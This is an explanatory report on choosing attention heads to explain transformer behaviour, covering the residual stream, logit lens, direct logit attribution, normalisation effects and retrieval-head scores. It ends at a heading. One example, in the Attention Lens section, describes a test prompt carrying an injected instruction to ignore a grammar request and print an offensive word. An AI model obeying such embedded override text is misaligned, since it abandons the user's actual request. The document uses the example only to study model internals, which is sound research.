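# Choosing a Few Attention Heads to Explain What a Transformer Does

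## What an attention head adds to a model's output

A transformer is a type of neural network introduced in 2017. Nearly all current language models, including ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes in text and returns a score for every word or word fragment that could come next. The text passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. Each head gathers information from earlier positions in the text and adds it to the position being processed. A small transformer has a hundred or more heads, and a large one has thousands.

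Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a model computes its output, using its internal activations and weights as well as its inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field. A common result is that a few heads produce a particular behaviour. To find those heads, a researcher measures what each head contributes, ranks the heads, chooses a cutoff, and tests the heads above it. This procedure depends on the transformer's architecture, in which a head affects the rest of the model only by adding a vector to a running sum.

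### One forward pass

A forward pass is one run of the model from text to scores. First the text becomes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 50,000 in GPT-2, a family of models OpenAI released in 2019). The model looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, and GPT-2 adds to it a second vector that encodes the token's position, giving one vector per position. Each vector has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small and can have tens of thousands in large models.

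These vectors are the starting value of the residual stream, the running sum that every later component reads from and adds to. In each layer, the attention heads act first, and they run in parallel. Each head reads the stream at the current position and earlier ones, computes a vector, and adds it at the current position. The MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron, a small network with one hidden layer) then reads the stream at a single position, computes a vector, and adds it there. Only attention heads carry information from one position to another, so if the vector at the last word of a sentence contains information about a name near the beginning, at least one attention head must have moved it there.

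After the last layer, a final normalisation step rescales the vector at each position. The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns it into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Each logit is the inner product of the normalised vector with that token's unembedding vector, which is one row of W_U. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. Adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is higher than another's by *d* is *e^d* times as probable.

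### Where a head reads and what it writes

A head has four weight matrices. At the current position *t*, W_Q turns the residual stream into a query vector. At every position *j* up to and including *t*, W_K produces a key vector and W_V a value vector. The score for position *j* is the inner product of the query and that position's key, divided by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax over positions turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to one. The head averages the value vectors using these weights. Its last matrix, W_O, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

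Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, write this out one source position at a time. The vector that head *h* of layer *l* adds at position *t* on account of position *j* is, in slightly simplified notation,

$$o_{t,j}^{(l,h)} = \alpha_{t,j}^{(l,h)} \, W_O^{(l,h)} \, v_j^{(l,h)}$$

where α is the attention weight and *v* the value vector. Summing over all *j* gives the head output.

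The formula has two factors, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) bases its account of attention on separating them. One factor is the attention weight, which depends on W_Q and W_K only through their product. This is the QK circuit, and it determines where the head reads. The other factor depends on W_V and W_O, also only through their product. This is the OV circuit, and it determines what the head writes if it reads there. The paper illustrates the separation with a thought experiment in which a model is run once to record every attention weight, then run again with the attention weights fixed at those values. If the model has no MLP layers, and leaving normalisation aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the only nonlinear part of a head is the choice of where to read.

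The two circuits need not match in any obvious way. Gema and colleagues describe a question whose answer is the name "Yuki", and a head that attends to the words "Eiffel Tower" in the source passage. The vector this head writes nevertheless raises the score of "Yuki". A second head could have exactly the same attention weights and write something unrelated.

The familiar diagrams of a transformer, with lines of varying thickness between words, are weak evidence about what a head does because they show the attention weights but not the OV circuit. In *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, Kadem and Zheng (2026) recount how researchers stopped treating such diagrams as explanations. In 2019, Jain and Wallace found that very different attention patterns could yield identical predictions, and Serrano and Smith found that deleting highly attended tokens often changed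 little.

### The residual stream as a sum

Standard descriptions of the transformer obscure the fact that heads add up. They stack the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiply it by one large output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this matrix into one block per head gives the same result: multiply each head's result by its own block, then add. The stacked version runs faster on a GPU, and the additive version is easier to reason about. Following the additions from the first layer to the last gives, at any token position,

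$$x_{\text{final}} = x_0 + \sum_{l} \Big( \sum_{h} a_{l,h} + m_l \Big)$$

where *x*₀ is the embedding, *a* the output of one head and *m* the output of one MLP layer. Nothing in this equation is approximate. For GPT-2 small, with 12 layers of 12 heads, it has 157 terms: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs (plus some constant bias vectors that are the same for every text). Newer designs keep the structure. Llama 3, for instance, uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share their keys and values, but each head still has its own queries and its own block of the output matrix.

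It is reasonable to look at one head by itself because its output is one term in a sum. The inner product of a sum with a direction equals the sum of each term's inner product with that direction, so every head has its own share of whatever one measures along it. A researcher can compute that share without first understanding the other 156 terms.

A toy model shows the addition at work. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers with no MLP layers and no normalisation on a stripped-down puzzle: given two names, one of which then occurs again, output the other. There were six names and 60 possible sequences in all. A model with one head failed, giving each of the two names a probability of about one half. A model with two heads made no errors. When Adhikari split its residual stream into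 parts, the first head's output lay closest to the direction "correct name plus incorrect name", and the second's closest to "correct name minus incorrect name". Add the two, and the incorrect name roughly cancels while the correct one is reinforced. (The division of labour is not perfect, since the second head's output also has a component along the first direction.)

In a full-size model, two complications come between this sum and a statement about the output.

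One complication is the final normalisation. In GPT-2 it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their spread, and applies fixed weights. The subtraction and the weights are linear, but the divisor depends on the whole vector, so a head's share of a logit depends slightly on every other component. Researchers usually take the divisor from the actual run and hold it fixed. The shares then add up to the logits of that run, and since the same number divides every term at a given position, the order of the heads on a given prompt does not change. But removing a head would change the divisor, so the head's share would not exactly predict the effect of removing it. *CoRect* (2026) treats the normalisation as locally linear in this way and therefore presents its split of the logits as an approximation.

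The second complication is that the terms, though they add up, do not arise independently. A head in layer 9 reads a stream that already contains the outputs of layers 0 to 8, so a change to a head in layer 7 can alter what the layer 9 head adds. Elhage and colleagues distinguish the routes by where the earlier output enters the later head. Output that enters through the query or the key changes where the later head reads, while output that enters through the value changes what it passes on. The sum therefore shows what each component added on this particular run, but not why. A head can contribute almost nothing directly to the final logit and still matter a great deal through its influence on later heads.

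### Too many heads to explain

GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which is few by present standards, though not many fewer than other small models have. Google's Gemma-2-2B has 208, with 8 in each of its 26 layers, according to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026). Larger models have far more. Published counts differ slightly for Gemma-4-31B, a 2026 model with 60 layers. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) gives 32 and 64 heads in alternating layers, while *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) counts 192 heads across six layers, or 32 per layer. Even at 32 per layer, the model has 1,920 heads.

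Nobody can read an explanation with 1,920 parts, especially when each part is large. Elhage and colleagues calculated that one head's OV circuit has around 2.5 billion entries for a vocabulary of 50,000 when written as a table of how attending to each token changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. Nobody can test every possible selection of heads either, since even the 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 subsets.

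A short list of heads looks feasible because most heads seem to do little for any one behaviour. The classic evidence comes from BERT, an older Google language model that also has 144 heads. Kadem and Zheng report that Michel and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of removing BERT's heads and found that most contributed minimally to performance. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) saw a similar concentration by a different method. They ran GPT-2 medium on 100 factual prompts such as "The capital of Norway is", translated head outputs into lists of words, and compared these with the words for the layer's combined attention output. In each layer, only the few heads with the largest output vectors shared many words with the combined output.

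Neither result shows that the omitted heads do nothing. Many small contributions can add up to a large one, and two heads that do the same job will each look dispensable when removed one at a time. A head that does nothing on factual prompts may be essential for closing brackets in code. A short list of heads is always specific to a behaviour and the set of prompts used to represent it.

### The standard example: indirect object identification

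The best-known list of this kind is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The paper studies GPT-2 small, which was already a minor model at the time and is now outdated, but later papers return to the same task so often that its terms are now widely used.

The task is to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. "John" is the subject and appears twice. Wang and colleagues generated prompts from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects, and scored the model by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The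 correct name's probability averaged only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to continuations that are neither name. The logit difference ignores those continuations, as well as anything that raises both names' logits equally. A head that only signalled that a name comes next would therefore score zero, even if that signal was useful.

A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits and found heads that they matched to these steps. They label a head by its layer and its number within the layer, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

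The **name-mover heads** (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) produce the answer. At the final word, "to", they attend to the earlier names, most strongly to "Mary", with an average attention weight of 0.59. They then write a vector that directly raises the logit of whichever name they attend to.

The **negative name-mover heads** (10.7 and 11.10) also attend to names but write in the opposite direction, so they lower the correct answer's score. A ranking that kept only helpful heads would leave them out. It is unclear why a trained model would contain such heads. Wang and colleagues speculate that they hedge the prediction and so limit the training loss when the model is wrong, but they did not test this.

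The **S-inhibition heads** (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10; the S stands for "subject") affect the output indirectly, through the name-mover heads. They are also active at the final word, where they attend mostly to the second "John". Their output enters the queries of the name-mover heads and turns the attention of those heads away from "John", so the OV circuit of one head feeds the QK circuit of another. The evidence for this role comes from activation patching, which copies an activation from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another and measures the change in output. Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of the four heads from runs on prompts in which the other name was repeated into runs on the original prompts. The logit difference went from 3.55 to −3.16, which means the model now favored "John" nearly as strongly as it had favored "Mary".

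Varying the source prompts also showed that these heads pass on both where the repeated name first appeared and which name it was, and that position matters more. The logit difference fell to −0.99 when only the position information was wrong, and to 1.77 when only the information about the name itself was swapped.

The remaining heads on the list either detect the repetition and pass that information to the S-inhibition heads, or are backups that take over when the main name-movers are missing. The list has 26 heads in total, 18% of the model's 144. The paper's figure of 1.1% is a share of all pairs of a head and a token position, which far outnumber the heads. Wang and colleagues call the whole set a circuit, meaning a subset of the model's components, with the connections between them, that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

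The circuit Wang and colleagues found describes only the attention part of the computation. Ablating a component means replacing its contribution with zero, with an average, or with its value on another prompt. When they ablated the MLP layers one at a time, the model still did well on the task, except when they ablated the first. When they ablated every MLP layer after the first at once, the model could no longer do the task. They left the role of those layers to later work.

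The circuit also describes only one model. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, a small set of heads again directly influenced the logits, but some of them did not attend to the two names, so the name-mover description did not fit those heads.

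## Reading one head by projecting its output onto the vocabulary

A head's output in GPT-2 small is a vector of 768 numbers that nobody can interpret just by looking at them. But the output is one term in the sum that the unembedding matrix W_U acts on, so a researcher can apply W_U to that term alone and see which tokens it favours.

### The logit lens on one head

The technique, known as the logit lens, dates from 2020 and originally read the residual stream between layers, as if the model had to stop there and answer. Katz and Belinkov define it for any vector *x* of the right width, which in this report's notation is

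$$\mathrm{LL}(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \, \mathrm{LN}(x)\big)$$

where LN is the model's final normalisation. To read one head, a researcher runs the model on a prompt and records the head output at the last position. The final normalisation and W_U then give a score for every token. The tokens at the top of the sorted list are those the head favours most, and the tokens at the bottom are those it pushes down.

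The projection needs the normalisation to give a useful word list. When Katz and Belinkov left it out while projecting the inputs to GPT-2's layers, the top tokens looked unrelated to the text. But the normalisation also discards information, because it divides a vector by its own spread. A head's output and a copy of it a hundred times smaller give practically the same words and probabilities, so the list reflects the output's direction but not its size.

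The bottom of the list matters as much as the top. Katz and Belinkov ran GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" prompt and projected the output of the negative name-mover head in layer 10. "Mary" ranked last in the vocabulary. A word list can also reveal little about the model's prediction. In the same layer, the top token for the combined attention output was "John", with "Mary" second at about 2%, but adding that output to the residual stream left "Mary" with a probability of almost 93%.

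### Word overlap in GPT-2 medium

Katz and Belinkov built VISIT, a tool that draws a forward pass as a graph of words, and first measured whether the words for individual heads meant anything. They used 100 factual prompts from the CounterFact dataset, all of which GPT-2 medium completed correctly. This sample is selective because the model gets only about 8% of CounterFact right and often continues with a word like "the". A second run on unfiltered prompts gave almost the same results.

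Their measure compares the 50 highest-ranked tokens of two vectors:

$$I_{50}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{\left|\,\mathrm{top}_{50}(x_1) \cap \mathrm{top}_{50}(x_2)\,\right|}{50}$$

A score of 1 means the two lists contain the same tokens. Two random sets of 50 tokens would score about 0.001. Two random vectors put through the lens score about 0.002, because the projection favours some tokens whatever the input.

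Katz and Belinkov projected each head's output onto the vocabulary before and after multiplication by W_O. Before multiplication, the head's average of value vectors has only 64 numbers, so they padded it with zeros to full width. The resulting words were unrelated to those from the layer's attention output, the layer's full output or the model's final output. After multiplication, the words clearly overlapped. The overlap was low in the first four to six of the 24 layers, grew with depth, and fell somewhat at the end.

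The difference arises because the 64 numbers are coefficients that determine how much of each row of W_O the head adds to the residual stream. They become a vector in the residual stream only after they are multiplied by W_O, and W_U gives meaningful scores only for vectors in that space. Any reading of a head in words therefore has to start from its output after W_O is applied.

Similarly, within each head, only the one to three value vectors with the most weight shared vocabulary with the head's output.

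Katz and Belinkov then sorted the heads in each layer by the norm (length) of their output vectors and found that the overlap was concentrated in the few heads with the largest norms. The same pattern held in GPT-2 XL, a model about four times as large. They interpret it as a kind of gate that lets some heads' content through the layer and holds back the rest.

This result is partly arithmetic, since the longest vectors in any sum mostly determine its direction. The empirical findings are that head norms within a layer are unequal enough for a few heads to dominate, and that the norms vary from prompt to prompt. The comparison also measures heads against the layer's own output. A head can change that output a great deal without affecting the choice between the right answer and a wrong one, so ranking heads by norm doesn't measure how much each contributes to the answer.

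### A forward pass drawn as a graph

VISIT uses these findings to decide what to draw. In the full graph, every node is a vector, such as a value vector, a head output or one row of an MLP's weight matrix, and every edge is a multiplication or an addition. This gives many thousands of nodes even for GPT-2 small, so VISIT prunes the graph. It scores each edge by its attention weight, the activation of the neuron it represents, or the norm of the vector the model adds there. It keeps the highest-scoring edges at each step and removes any node left with no edges. The pruned graph keeps every head but shows only the earlier positions each one attends to most.

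Each remaining node's label is its top token, and its colour shows how highly the node ranks the model's final answer. Wider edges mark higher scores.

Katz and Belinkov show one attention layer of GPT-2 processing the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of". The probability of "Tokyo" in the residual stream rises from below 1% before the layer's heads act to 25% afterwards. The two largest heads are labelled "Yamato", the top word in a list of Japanese concepts, and "cities". Further back, a value vector from the token "Japan" has a word list closely related to "Tokyo". They conclude that the two heads together produce the answer.

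Two heads can add up to "Tokyo" even if neither is labelled "Tokyo", because a label that shows only the top token hides each head's contribution to "Tokyo". Suppose one head gives "Yamato" 5, "Tokyo" 4 and "cities" 0, while the other gives "cities" 5, "Tokyo" 4 and "Yamato" 0. "Tokyo" is second on both lists, but it has the highest total, with 8 to the others' 5.

The example remains a hypothesis about how GPT-2 finds the capital, because Katz and Belinkov did not intervene on the heads to see whether "Tokyo" would disappear without them. They also acknowledge that pruning assumes strong activations are the important ones, and that a graph without the weaker components might mislead. The graph is a quick way to find heads worth testing, and it did well on the one task where its labels could be checked against independent results. Its labels for GPT-2 small on the "Mary and John" prompt matched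 the name-mover and negative name-mover heads that Wang and colleagues had identified by more laborious methods.

### Lenses trained for the purpose

W_U was trained on the residual stream after the last layer, so it may not work on anything earlier. Belrose and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. According to the documentation for their *Tuned Lens* software, representations may rotate, shift or stretch from one layer to the next. To address this, they train a small correction for each layer that converts the stream at that point into a form W_U can decode.

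The tuned lens works on the whole residual stream. *Attention Lens* (Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to single heads by training a separate matrix for each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small. Each matrix converts its head's output into vocabulary scores. It was trained to bring those scores, as probabilities, as close as possible to the model's final output, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

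The lenses are large and take a lot of compute to train. Each has about 38 million parameters, and the full set has 5.5 billion, more than thirty times as many as the model being studied. Training took about 1,200 GPU hours for each layer's twelve lenses, or roughly 14,000 in all. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) consider the approach hard to scale to models with billions of parameters. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024) describes the same tool a year later and still reports lenses only for GPT-2 small.

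Sakarvadia and colleagues report that their lenses give richer descriptions than W_U does. In one example, head 9.8 returned mostly punctuation and function words for a request to correct a sentence's grammar. When the prompt also contained an instruction to ignore the request and print "Nazi", the same head returned "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". But their evidence consists of examples like this one, and they left quantitative evaluation to later work.

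The training objective is another reason for caution, because it rewards a lens for predicting the model's final output from one head, even if the head does nothing to produce that output. If a head's output merely correlates with the answer, a lens with 38 million parameters can learn to predict the answer from that correlation. Sakarvadia and colleagues themselves suspect that a better objective would relate a head to the model's input.

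The problems with early layers are a weaker objection to plain W_U when it is applied to heads. A head's output stays in the residual stream until the end, unless later components cancel it, and W_U then acts on it directly. W_U is therefore the correct matrix for this direct effect at every depth. A nonsensical word list for an early head means that the head has little sensible direct influence on the output, though later layers may still use what it wrote. Plain W_U is also useful for ranking heads because their scores add up to the model's own logits, a property that separately trained lenses lose.

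### Direct logit attribution

Direct logit attribution uses that property to split a logit, or the difference between two logits, into one contribution from each component. Unlike the word list, it keeps the size of each head's output.

The derivation starts from the final residual stream as a sum of components, *x* = Σ *cᵢ*, where each *cᵢ* is the embedding, one head output or one MLP output. It is simplest for RMS normalisation, which Llama and many other recent models use. This divides *x* by its root mean square,

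$$\rho = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k x_k^2}$$

where *d* is the width of the stream, and then multiplies each entry by a learned gain *γ*. Write *u_y* for the unembedding vector of the correct token and *u_y′* for that of a rival. Each logit is an inner product with the same normalised vector, so the difference is

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = (u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot \frac{\gamma \odot x}{\rho}$$

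where ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The gain can move across the inner product. Setting *w* = *γ* ⊙ (*u_y* − *u_y′*) and replacing *x* by its sum gives

$$\mathrm{logit}(y) - \mathrm{logit}(y') = \frac{1}{\rho} \sum_i w \cdot c_i$$

The logit difference therefore equals the sum of all components' projections onto *w*, divided by the final normalisation scale. This formula needs two small adjustments for GPT-2's LayerNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of *x*, which has the same effect as subtracting *w*'s mean from *w*, and adds a learned bias, which contributes the same constant for every prompt.

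Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, use this identity to check their code. They gave models twelve sentences with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar" and asked for the label of a thirteenth. The summed projections matched the model's actual logit difference with a mean error of 0.045 nats in Qwen3-4B and 0.048 in SmolLM3-3B. (A nat is one unit of logit difference.)

Qwen's logit difference averaged 0.68. Attention heads in the last six of its 36 layers contributed 0.66 to this, heads in the nine layers before those contributed 0.14, and the late MLP layers contributed −0.11. No single head contributed more than 0.2. But Gao and Gao's interventions showed that the earlier heads retrieve the label and the later heads pass it on to the logits, so the earlier heads matter more than their direct contribution suggests.

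### Choosing a target

The choice of *w* determines what counts as the behaviour, and a different choice can change the ranking of the heads.

The simplest target is the logit of the correct token. It requires no rival token for comparison, which makes it suitable for ordinary text. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured heads this way on a million tokens of the Pile, a large collection of training text, with the actual next token as the target. Because a head can raise this logit by raising all logits equally, they first subtracted the average logit across the vocabulary.

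A logit difference is a more precise measure, but it depends on which rival token the answer is compared with. Suppose the prompt is "The capital of Norway is" and the answer is "Oslo". If the rival is "Stockholm", heads that distinguish Norway from Sweden should score highly, and heads that only signal a capital city should score near zero. If the rival is "the", which is closer to the mistake GPT-2 medium tends to make, the heads that signal a capital city would count. Either rival is acceptable, but a list of "the heads that recall capitals" should state which one was used.

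The top-*k* list from the logit lens doesn't require an answer in advance, so it is useful for exploration. But it is a poor basis for ranking heads, because token ranks do not add up across heads, as the "Tokyo" example showed. Katz and Belinkov also concede that their overlap score counts two words with the same meaning as a mismatch.

A target can also be a group of tokens. Basile and colleagues tried a simple version as a baseline in Mistral-7B, scoring each head by the average logit it gave to country names. Reversing the sign of the top-scoring heads hurt the model's answers to trivia questions as much when the answer was not a country as when it was. The heads mattered for answering questions, but their high scores for country names did not show that they specialized in countries. Methods that fit a concept's words jointly across many prompts try to correct this.

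With any of these targets, the researcher can also project only the part of a head's output that comes from one source position, because that output is itself a sum over source positions.

### A toy case with three heads

Ranking heads by norm can give a different order from ranking them by projection, even in a residual stream with only two numbers. Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 0) for "Mary" and (0, 1) for "John", with all gains equal to 1. The answer direction *w* is then (1, −1). Three heads and the rest of the model write the vectors below, which sum to (5, 4).

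| Component | Writes | Norm | Projection onto (1, −1) | Share of the logit difference | Logit difference without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3 | 0.66 | −0.63 |
| Head B | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Head C | (−1, 0.5) | 1.12 | −1.5 | −0.33 | 0.51 |
| Rest | (0.5, 1) | 1.12 | −0.5 | −0.11 | 0.39 |

The projections sum to 1. The root mean square of (5, 4) is 4.53, so the logit difference is 1/4.53, or 0.22 in favour of "Mary".

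Head B ranks first by norm, but head A ranks first by projection. Head B contributes nothing by the second measure because it raises both names by the same amount. A projection equals the norm of the head output times the norm of *w* times the cosine of the angle between them, so the norm limits how much a head can contribute directly. Head B has the highest limit of the three heads, but its output is orthogonal to *w*.

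Head C would rank last by norm, but it favours "John" more than anything else in the table does. Ranking by signed projection puts it at the bottom, where a negative name-mover head would also fall.

The last column shows the result of removing each component and recomputing the normalisation. Without head A, the model prefers "John", as the head's projection would suggest. Head B's projection is zero, yet removing it more than doubles the preference for "Mary", from 0.22 to 0.49. The other components' outputs don't change, and their projections still total 1. But the remaining vectors sum to (2.5, 1.5), whose root mean square is only 2.06, so normalisation divides the same total by a smaller number.

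### The normalisation problem

The toy case exaggerates, because a real head is one of hundreds of terms and removing it changes the scale far less. Even so, the effect in real models is considerable. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, measured it for every head in GPT-2 small. They used 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens each and the logit of the correct next token. For a head output *c* and a final stream *r*, they computed the exact direct effect,

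$$\mathrm{DE}(c) = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r) - W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(r - c)$$

which recomputes the normalisation after subtracting the head and leaves every other component as it was. They compared this with direct logit attribution, which keeps the scale from the original run. The average gap between the two was 49% of the average size of the exact effect, with a 95% confidence interval from 30% to 66%. The same calculation for the three heads in the toy case gives 35%.

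Rushing and Nanda derive where the gap comes from. Let *S* be the scale before a head is replaced or removed and *S′* the scale afterwards. If no other component changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\,\mathrm{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\mathrm{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\,\mathrm{DE}_{\mathrm{head}}$$

where the last factor is the change in the head's own share, measured at the original scale. The second term is roughly what direct logit attribution predicts. The first has nothing to do with what the head wrote towards the answer. It magnifies whatever the rest of the model had already produced. The formula applies equally to a logit difference, and for head B the first term accounts for everything: the ratio of scales is 2.196, and 1.196 × 0.221 gives 0.264, the whole rise from 0.221 to 0.485.

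Removing a head usually shrinks the scale, so the first term tends to support a correct prediction. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this is because components often write in similar directions, so removing one shortens their sum. They examined a last-layer head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head had the largest direct effect. The scale fell on 91% of those tokens when they replaced the head's output with its value on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. For another last-layer head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head had been supporting it. Across several models, the change of scale made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, which they present only as a rough figure.

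Small changes of scale matter because the first term multiplies the full logit, which is usually much larger than one head's contribution. If the correct token has a logit of 15, a ratio of 1.02 adds 0.3, enough to mask much of the loss of a head that contributed 0.5. For a logit difference of 3.56, the average on the "Mary and John" task, the same ratio adds only 0.07. This is another reason to use a logit difference as the target. Baroni and colleagues measured their 49% figure on single logits, so it would need to be measured again for logit differences.

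Heimersheim's *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) describes the normalisation layers as a long-standing hindrance to the field and freezing the scale as the common workaround. Frozen shares at least add up to the logits of the original run, unlike exact direct effects. In the toy case, the exact direct effects of the four components sum to 0.13, while the logit difference is 0.22. Averaging frozen shares over prompts needs some care, because dividing by each prompt's own scale gives more weight to prompts where the scale is small.

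Baroni and colleagues removed the problem by replacing the varying divisor in GPT-2 with a fixed number, one normalisation layer at a time, and training the model briefly after each replacement. For GPT-2 small, this took 300 training steps and reduced prediction quality only slightly. In the resulting model, direct logit attribution and the exact direct effect agreed completely. But the altered models are more overconfident than the originals, and Baroni and colleagues advise caution in using them as stand-ins because their internals are similar but not identical.

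## Ranking heads by what they write towards an answer

Direct logit attribution gives each head a score on one prompt. To rank heads this way, a researcher must also choose a behaviour to study, a set of prompts and a rule for combining the scores. Much of this work concerns retrieval, in which a model answers a question using a fact somewhere in a long prompt. Early retrieval scores ranked heads by where they attend, while a more recent one ranks them by what they write.

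### Scores based on attention

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, built their score on the needle-in-a-haystack test. The tester inserts a sentence containing a fact (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it. As the model generates its answer, a head gets credit for a token on two conditions. The position with the head's highest attention weight must lie in the needle, and the token at that position must be the one the model generates. The head's score is

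$$\mathrm{score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

where *k* is the set of tokens in the needle and *g_h* the set of those that the head copied. A head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9.

Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens. They called a head a retrieval head if its average exceeded 0.1. Only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, while 45% to 73% scored exactly zero. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained further on long texts, accuracy on the test was 63.6% after masking the 20 highest-scoring heads and 94.7% after masking 20 random heads.

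An average can hide a head that is active on only a few tokens. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) applies the same two conditions at each step separately, so a head scores 1 or 0 for each generated token. The paper argues that the set of active heads changes as the model generates its answer.

The score is based on a guess that if a head attends to "sandwich" just as the model outputs "sandwich", the head probably supplied the word. It never measures what the head writes. The guess is reasonable for copying, but it does not cover answers that the model has to work out.

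*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of such answers, in which the question and the needle share almost no words. A needle in this style might be "Yuki lives next to the Eiffel Tower", with the question "Which character has been to France?" Suppose a head attends most to "Tower" while the model outputs "Yuki". The two tokens differ, so the head gets no credit from Wu and colleagues' score, however strongly it pushes the model towards "Yuki".

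It may seem odd that a head can read "Eiffel Tower" and write "Yuki". But by the middle layers, the residual stream at "Tower" contains much more than the word itself. An earlier head may have copied the name forward from the start of the sentence. The later head then only has to find the landmark and pass on the name stored there. (This particular route needs the name to come before the landmark, since heads cannot read ahead. NoLiMa uses both word orders.)

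The name does appear in the needle, so a head could also get credit by attending to it directly, but this seems to happen rarely. When Gema and colleagues computed the copying score on NoLiMa, the top head averaged 0.03, compared with 0.97 on the standard test. They attribute the gap to the scoring rule, not to a difference in how the model retrieves information.

A looser attention score doesn't require the tokens to match. *DySCO* (2026) adds up a head's attention from every token of the question to every token of the document that contains the answer, and keeps the top 1% or 2% of heads. This could find the head that reads "Eiffel Tower", but it could also find any head that has the same attention weights and writes something irrelevant.

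### Logit-Contribution Scoring

Gema and colleagues designed Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS) to tell those two heads apart. It applies direct logit attribution to one source position at a time. If the model generates the correct token *y* at step *t*, position *j* contributes

$$\phi_{t,j} = u_y \cdot o_{t,j} = \alpha_{t,j} \; u_y \cdot W_O v_j$$

through a given head, where *u_y* is the unembedding vector of *y*. The contribution is large only if the head attends to the position and also writes towards the answer from there. Gema and colleagues illustrate this with two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower". Head A gives it an attention weight of 0.30 but writes at right angles to "Yuki", so it contributes about 0. Head B gives it only 0.08 and contributes 1.3. An attention score would prefer head A.

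The formula leaves out the final normalisation. Omitting the divisor doesn't change the order of the heads at a given step, but it gives steps where the residual stream has a large norm more weight in an average. Omitting the learned gain is riskier because it could reorder the heads. The formula also targets a single logit, so a head that raised the names of all the characters equally would get credit for "Yuki".

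LOCOS next compares the needle with the rest of the text. Let *L* be the number of tokens in the needle and *N* the number in the whole context. The score at one step is

$$C_t = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j} \;-\; \frac{L}{N-L} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_{t,j}$$

The fraction rescales the second sum to the length of the needle. Without it, a long haystack could outweigh the needle through many tiny contributions.

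In an invented example, a 10-token needle sits in a context of 1,010 tokens. A head contributes 1.3 to the correct logit from the needle and 5.0 from the other 1,000 tokens. The outside contribution is multiplied by the ratio of needle tokens to other tokens, 10/1,000 or 0.01, which reduces it to 0.05, so the score is 1.3 − 0.05 = 1.25. Most of the head's total contribution of 6.3 comes from outside the needle, but the average needle token contributes 26 times as much as the average token outside it.

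A second head that contributes 0.02 from every token would add 20.2 in total, more than three times as much, but score zero. This is deliberate, because such a head might simply favour common names whichever tokens it attends to. But LOCOS therefore ranks heads by how much more they contribute from the needle than from elsewhere, not by their total contribution to the answer. Gema and colleagues acknowledge that the score can miss heads that gather information from many places, especially if other parts of the text are also relevant to the answer.

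The last step is to average over prompts. Gema and colleagues keep the trials in which the model's output contains more than half the words of the reference answer. Within those trials, they average over all the steps at which the model generates a correct answer token, weighting each step equally. Suppose a head scores 1.25 and 0.95 on the two tokens of one answer and 0.20 on the single token of another. Its final score is 0.80, whereas averaging within each trial first would give 0.65. Answers that split into more tokens therefore count for more. Since only successful trials are included, the ranking contains no information about heads that lead the model to a wrong answer.

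### When the score reduces to attention

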